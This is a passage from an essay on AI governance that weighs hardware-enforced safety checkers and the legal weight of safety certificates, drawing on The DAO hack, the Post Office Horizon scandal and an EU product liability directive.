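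Protection against old software can also block an urgent fix. Chips often refuse any version older than the one installed, so that an attacker cannot bring back a flawed checker. But most of the Airbus aircraft were fixed by reinstalling the older version. To do the same with a checker, keyholders would have to quickly sign the old version again under a new version number.

Tegmark and Omohundro describe their scheme as a generalisation of smart contracts, which are programs that enforce agreements on a blockchain. In 2016 someone used a flaw in the code of one such contract, an investment fund on the Ethereum blockchain called The DAO, to take about 3.6 million ether, then worth some $50 million. The code permitted the withdrawals, but a month later most of the network agreed to run new software that returned the money, while a minority kept the original record. People could correct the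 mistake because they were able to change the software underneath the contract. Chips designed to make that impossible would remove this last resort, so I would want any hardware scheme to preserve a slow, public way for several governments to replace the rules.

### What a certificate should count for in court

After a flood, a court would have to decide how far to trust the dam's certificate. English law on computer evidence is a cautionary example. From 1984, anyone relying on a computer record in a criminal trial had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, considered this impractical, and Parliament repealed the rule in 1999. Courts then presumed that a computer had worked correctly unless there was evidence that it had not.

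Because its accounting system, Horizon, showed money missing, the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of people who ran its branches. Including cases brought by other prosecutors, more than 900 people were wrongly convicted. Defendants had to point to a fault in the system, but the Post Office and Fujitsu, Horizon's supplier, held the error records. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament quashed most of the rest in 2024.

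The presumption was only part of the cause. The Court of Appeal concentrated on the Post Office's failure to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon, but the presumption made that failure more damaging because defendants without the records had little chance of raising a doubt. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice began a call for evidence on reform, which closed in April. Deciding which evidence a new rule should cover is difficult, since requiring proof that every computer worked would burden cases that depend on a simple text message.

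A court could safely presume that an accredited checker accepted the dam's certificate, because either side can rerun the checker. It should not presume that the inflow model was right or that the specification covered every serious harm. Otherwise a flooded resident would have to find the mistake in a model that only the operator understands, a burden much like the one the Horizon defendants faced. California's approach of treating an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence would suit the model and the specification better.

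An EU directive on defective products, including software, requires a court to presume that a product was defective if its maker fails to disclose evidence the court has ordered it to produce. The directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. An AI law could adapt this rule to let an operator rely on the certificate only after handing over its world model, its failed proofs and every flaw report it had received.
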